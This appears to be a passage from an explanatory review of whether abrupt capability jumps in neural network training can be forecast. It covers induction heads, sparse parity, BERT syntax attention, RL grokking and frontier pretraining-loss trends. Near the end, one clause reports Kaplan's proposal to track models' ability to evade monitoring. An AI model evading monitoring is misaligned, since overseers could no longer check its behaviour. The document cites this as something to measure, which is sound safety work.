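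The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped", or held at their ideal behaviour from the first step. They concluded that three parts interact: marking each position with the previous token, matching the query to the right position, and copying the answer to the output. The loss fell smoothly when the network had only the copying left to learn, and fairly smoothly when it had only the matching left. When the network had to learn these parts together, the plateau and the jump returned.

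A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose the three parts have strengths a, b and c, the output is the product abc, and training reduces the error ½(1 − abc)². The slope that drives a is then bc(1 − abc), which is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1 and about 0.22 when they are 0.5. Each part grows slowly while the other two are weak, and growth in any of them speeds up the rest. On this account, a network makes progress throughout the plateau, but so little at first that the loss barely moves.

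*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most influenced the formation of induction heads and found that these examples were spread evenly over training rather than concentrated around the jump. When the researchers swapped influential examples from earlier or later stages into the window of the jump, they promoted induction heads better than random examples did. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window.

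The length of the plateau depends partly on how hard it is to find the right position in the context. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal model that reads N pairs of items and labels and must recall the label of one item. They proved that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of N. The growth is quadratic because an untrained head spreads its attention over the whole context, which dilutes the useful signal in proportion to N at each of the circuit's two attention steps.

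The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only three quantities can change and that the correct pair always comes last. In this model the previous-token step emerges last during training, whereas in language models it emerges first. The proof is better evidence about how distractors slow learning than about when each step emerges in a real training run.

### A formula for the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived a timetable from experiments. They trained small language models on web text, varying the batch size B (how many chunks of text the model processes per update) and the context size C (how many tokens each chunk contains). Their fitted formula is:

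updates before induction heads emerge = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the two factors in the denominator are about 2.79 and 73.5, which gives roughly 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads begin to form after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates needed by about 35% but raises the number of tokens needed by about 30%.

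Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. The researchers trained models of up to 350 million parameters and also checked existing models of up to 7 billion. The predicted and observed formation times had a correlation of 0.986. Repeating six of the configurations with two more random starts changed the formation times little.

Longer contexts make induction heads form earlier in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments but later in Muşat and colleagues' model. Aoyama and colleagues explain that, in ordinary text, a longer context also provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, which outweigh the extra distractors. The repetitions also have to be reliable, because induction heads never formed in artificial text where the second word of a pair followed a repeated first word only 10% of the time, however common the repetitions were.

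The formula is less accurate for some models outside the original experiments. Olsson and colleagues' small models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update. With those settings, the formula predicts the change before 400 million tokens, but Olsson and colleagues observed it at 1 to 3 billion. The models' contexts were longer than those used to fit the formula, and their learning rate, which the formula does not include, was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

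OLMo, another public series, raises a similar problem. Aoyama and colleagues left it out because they thought its earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that a first-generation OLMo model was still below the threshold for copying at 8 billion tokens and passed it by 12 billion. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the induction circuit in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to the checkpoint at 23 billion. For updates of about 4 million tokens, the formula predicts little more than 1 billion. The studies' different criteria for when a head has formed seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Batch and context size clearly affect when induction heads form, but the constant in the formula probably depends on other parts of the training recipe.

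Xu also found that some early induction heads later lost the function and other heads gained it, so only about a third of the heads in the combined early and final circuits belonged to both. A forecast of the jump therefore predicts when the model can first do induction, but gives little information about which heads will do it in the finished model.

### Forecasting individual runs

The formula predicts the same formation time for all runs with the same settings. In a single-author preprint on small models, Howe tried to forecast each run separately by watching for the previous-token head. That head is a natural progress measure because the induction head depends on its output.

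Public checkpoints confirm that previous-token heads form before induction heads. In Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion, the induction score had reached 0.93. The second generation of OLMo had a previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but could not yet copy. It could by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. These checkpoints are too far apart to test a forecast of individual runs, and there is only one run per configuration.

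Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random starts, on an artificial language. The step at which they became able to copy ranged from 5,650 to 7,400. An alarm triggered when the previous-token score reached 0.10 came a median of 975 steps before the jump in copying. A rule based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, was equally good at ranking the runs by when they jumped, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, by which time the jump was under way.

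Howe then stopped adjusting the rule, which predicted a jump between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The prediction was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different language. The improvement over a simple guess is useful but modest. In the original 30 runs, always predicting step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps, and using the alarm reduced the maximum error to about 150.

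A good alarm must also stay silent when a network will not learn induction. Howe's alarm did so on "blocked" networks, which could not learn induction either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Howe then designed a language to cause false alarms, in which knowing the previous token helps with prediction even without repetition. Previous-token heads formed because they were useful on their own, and the alarm went off in 10 of 10 blocked runs. Requiring some early sign of copying at the same time removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice on runs that learned induction.

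The interval between the alarm and the jump was not fixed either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the jump came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the jump would be expected near step 5,950. Howe found this ratio after the runs, then set a range around it and tested that range at a new learning rate. The jump fell within the range in all 5 runs.

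In Howe's 30 runs, the wait after the alarm was always between 825 and 1,125 steps. This regularity fits the steady mutual reinforcement described by Singh and colleagues better than the explanation in *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), another single-author preprint. Dong argues that the last parts of a circuit form together in a chance event, with no reward for getting only some of them right. If the wait ended purely by chance, its length should vary widely from run to run. Dong also used the previous-token head to estimate when induction appeared in public models, with a median error of 5% on six models not used for fitting.

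Howe had first tried the same approach on 466 grokking runs. For networks learning handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice, about 60% of the delay. It relied on the size of the weights tracking generalisation to avoid false alarms, and it failed when Howe altered the training to break that relationship. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than others that were about to grok.

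## Whether gradual progress lies beneath other jumps, and what this means for forecasting

Howe could forecast induction heads by watching an earlier component that they depend on. The claim that every sudden gain depends on earlier, continuous and measurable change is much broader. It would be false if nothing relevant changed before some jump, or if the relevant change was itself abrupt.

### A task with no partial credit

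The best theoretical support for the claim comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studies a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of n random signs, +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network must learn from examples which k positions determine the answer.

Suppose each of 50 positions holds a sign, +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the signs at positions 3, 17 and 41. If these are −1, +1 and −1, the answer is +1, and flipping any one of them flips the answer. Someone who has found positions 3 and 17 but not 41 can guess no better than chance, because the sign at position 41 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Of the 19,600 possible sets of three positions, only the correct one makes it possible to beat chance.

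The networks saw new random examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. With most designs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject blind search as the explanation, though a network could produce this pattern by trying combinations at random until it found the right one. A blind search sometimes succeeds early by chance, yet in a million runs none finished much sooner than the typical run. The finishing time depended mostly on the random starting weights, and much less on which examples the network then saw. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas a wider network searching blindly would try more combinations at once.

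No single position correlates with the answer across all inputs, but training can still make progress because each neuron responds to only some inputs, and among those a position can correlate with the answer. In a smaller task with five positions, where the answer is the product of the first two signs, a neuron that responds only when at least three signs are +1 responds to 16 of the 32 possible inputs. The second sign is +1 in 11 of those 16, so the answer equals the first sign in 11. The answer equals the third sign, which is irrelevant, in only 7. Training therefore strengthens the neuron's connections to the first two positions and slightly weakens its connections to the other three.

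Barak and colleagues proved that a difference of this kind also exists for longer inputs, and that a two-layer network can use it to learn the task. The proof assumes specially chosen starting weights and a number of examples per step that grows roughly as n^k. With that many examples, a single step reveals the right positions, so the proof shows that training has a signal to follow but does not explain the plateau.

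For the plateau, they analysed a simpler network. It divides the positions into k groups, each containing exactly one relevant position, forms a weighted sum of the signs in each group, and multiplies the k sums together. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. This is much like the mutual reinforcement that Singh and colleagues described for the parts of an induction head. With three groups of 100 positions and every weight starting at 1, the relevant weights at time t equal 1/(1 − t), and the error works out roughly as follows:

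| Time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each relevant weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Error | 50.0% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 34% | 6% | 0% |

The relevant weights double in the first half of the run, but the error barely changes because each relevant sign still competes with 99 others. Barak and colleagues proved that, as the groups get larger, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time the network takes to solve the task.

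Neither proof covers the ordinary networks, trained on small batches, in which Barak and colleagues had seen most of the plateaus. For those networks, they measured the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This measure grew gradually during the plateau and looked different when they trained a network on random answers. Unlike the measures of Nanda and colleagues, it requires no knowledge of the solution, though Barak and colleagues present it as a preliminary exploration.

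The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. The error fell steadily from the start in two of the designs tested, both wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k.

### Runs that differ only in their random start

Because the starting weights matter so much, a description of the set-up is not enough to forecast a particular run. Some of the million parity runs took far longer than the typical one, and Barak and colleagues counted a configuration as successful if at least 5 of 25 random starts solved the task. When Fu and colleagues ran addition twice with one optimiser, only one run grokked.

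Averages are misleading in such cases. If half of the runs end at 100% accuracy and half at 0%, the average is 50%, which no run reached. A gradual rise in the share of successful runs can also look like a jump. Suppose the share grows smoothly with the amount of training data, and a researcher trains one network for each amount. The results will switch from failure to success at a point that depends partly on the networks' random starts. A forecast for a single run has to use measurements from that run, as Howe's alarm did.

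### A precursor that is itself abrupt

In language models, an ability can have a precursor that gives little warning of it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as linking adjectives to their nouns or verbs to their objects. The researchers measured how accurately they could read a sentence's grammatical structure from the attention heads alone.

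The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score rose sharply at the beginning of this drop and then levelled off. The model's accuracy on the kind of grammatical sentence pairs that Muckatira and colleagues also used jumped only afterwards. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so they were not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

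To test whether the ability depends on the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues trained other copies with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. The pattern did not form, and neither did the more complex grammatical abilities. Like the smeared-key experiment on induction heads, this is good causal evidence, though imperfect. A word's grammatical neighbours are often the most informative words in the sentence, so a model penalised for attending to them may struggle with grammar for reasons other than the missing pattern.

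Syntactic attention therefore meets two of the conditions for a progress measure, since it changes before the grammatical ability does and has a causal link to it, but it fails another because it doesn't change smoothly. A researcher watching it would have had less than 10,000 steps' notice of the grammatical jump and no notice of the jump in attention. Chen and colleagues saw one earlier sign, a fall in the number of dimensions that the model's internal representations occupied, but that fall was also steep and came immediately before the attention pattern formed.

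The penalised models also had a sharp drop in loss, at around step 6,000, when they apparently learned another way to improve. A sudden drop in loss can therefore be a sign that a model has changed, but it may not be enough to identify which ability the model has gained.

### Jumps beneath a smooth curve

Conversely, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many jumps that happen at different times. If a model learns each of a thousand skills suddenly, but at different points in training, its average loss will decline smoothly.

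Their method follows the loss on each token separately instead of averaging over the data. It then divides each change in a token's loss among different directions in which the weights moved. Each direction's share is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various checkpoints. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction, assuming that such tokens depend on the same skill.

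They tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 357 + 268, the units add up to 15, so the model has to write 5 and carry 1 into the tens column. When the researchers grouped the answer's digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups separated units, tens, hundreds and thousands, but didn't separate digits that involved a carry from those that didn't. In the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction first, this rose to 97%, although they had given the method no information about carrying.

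In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For example, one group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

There is better evidence that the average curve hides individual skills than that each skill arrives in a jump. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and they call it hidden if that moment falls after the overall loss has flattened. By this definition, 35.5% of their groups in the addition task had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none when they used ordinary loss curves. But even a gentle curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the percentage is better evidence of timing than of abruptness. The graphs do show some steep changes in individual components of the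 loss. The full loss on the same tokens was smoother, so the model's ability to carry digits may have improved more gradually than those components did.

Even with these reservations, the result weakens the possible argument that individual abilities are predictable because the average loss is. The method also requires frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition task), which would take a lot of computing resources for a large model.

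### Reinforcement learning

A model learning to predict text gets information from every token, because even a tiny increase in the right token's probability lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward is all or nothing, a model that always fails gets no information. The threshold for success is then part of the training process, not just a choice researchers made when plotting the results.

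*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, an old computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program in an invented language, such as a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. The starting model, which had 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

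The training method compared 16 attempts at the same puzzle and reinforced the better ones. When all 16 failed, no attempt stood out to reinforce, and training that rewarded only complete success made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This score improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

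Sun and colleagues had success combining the two rewards, giving partial credit during a warm-up and then rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps after the switch, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it surged, and the model ended up solving nearly all the puzzles. They call this grokking, although it differs from the original phenomenon because the model had not first memorised a set of answers. They also report similar behaviour with other models and kinds of problem.

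Partial credit is close to a progress measure here. It moved first and more smoothly, and the success of the warm-up indicates a causal link. An observer could have used it to see that the jump had become possible, but it would have been little help in predicting when, because partial credit can level off long before the jump.

The 450 steps may hide a good deal of progress. Each step involved 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would succeed about once every 13 steps, and at just under 1%, seven or eight times per step. This nearly hundredfold improvement would look like a flat line on a graph running from 0% to 100%. Sun and colleagues describe the period as exploration that ended when the model discovered the key strategy, which suggests sudden improvement. Steady growth from a tiny success rate could look the same, but plotting the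 rate on a logarithmic scale would help to tell them apart.

The initial score of zero is also consistent with a very low but nonzero success rate. The score comes from 12,800 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts would fail all of them about half the time. Testing for rare successes could therefore give some warning before reinforcement learning begins, but detecting very rare ones would take an enormous number of attempts.

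### Forecasting at the frontier

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their loss. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by log-perplexity, the average loss per token, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it can complete a task, but he finds that it tracks real-world performance surprisingly well.

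*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that OpenAI had held back from training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and about 17% a year in the later one.

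These figures compare successive models, so the bend in the trend doesn't show whether any ability appeared suddenly during a single training run.

The cause of the bend is uncertain. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This fits a delay followed by catching up. He also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, so losses per token before and after the change are not strictly comparable unless the figures correct for it. The held-out dataset is also small.

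Average loss is the easiest of these measures to forecast, at least when the developer knows how a model will be trained. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Extrapolating by date is riskier. Extending OpenAI's earlier trend beyond February 2026 would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement that followed. Trends over time reflect both better methods and decisions about how much computing power to buy, and Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against the computation used.

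Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, which is one of Kaplan's main objections to using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capabilities. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, reports that Kaplan's reply also compared o3 with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan wants companies to also track capabilities after all training is finished, along with models' ability to evade monitoring and their contribution to AI research. If jumps like the one Sun and colleagues found occur in frontier models, they would happen after pretraining, so a pretraining measurement could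 not detect them.

Forecasting a particular ability is harder than forecasting loss. Lorica writes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of progress in the algorithms for training AI could come as early as 2027. But an association found afterwards does not show at what loss the next ability will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objecting that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's scale.

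A more specific forecast requires knowing what the ability is, how to test for it and which component it depends on. Researchers already knew all three for induction heads, so Aoyama and colleagues could fit a formula to when these heads form, and Howe could set an alarm. Nobody has identified comparable components behind the ability to design a better training algorithm, so forecasting that ability from loss alone is closer to extending a trend than to tracking a precursor.

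An ability nobody has thought to measure is even harder to forecast, because there is no test to run at each checkpoint and no known component to watch. The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues partly addresses this, since it detected carrying without being given a definition of it. But it was applied to checkpoints from a finished run, and it can only detect skills that affect the loss on the examples researchers chose to track. A person also has to look at each group of tokens and recognise what they have in common.
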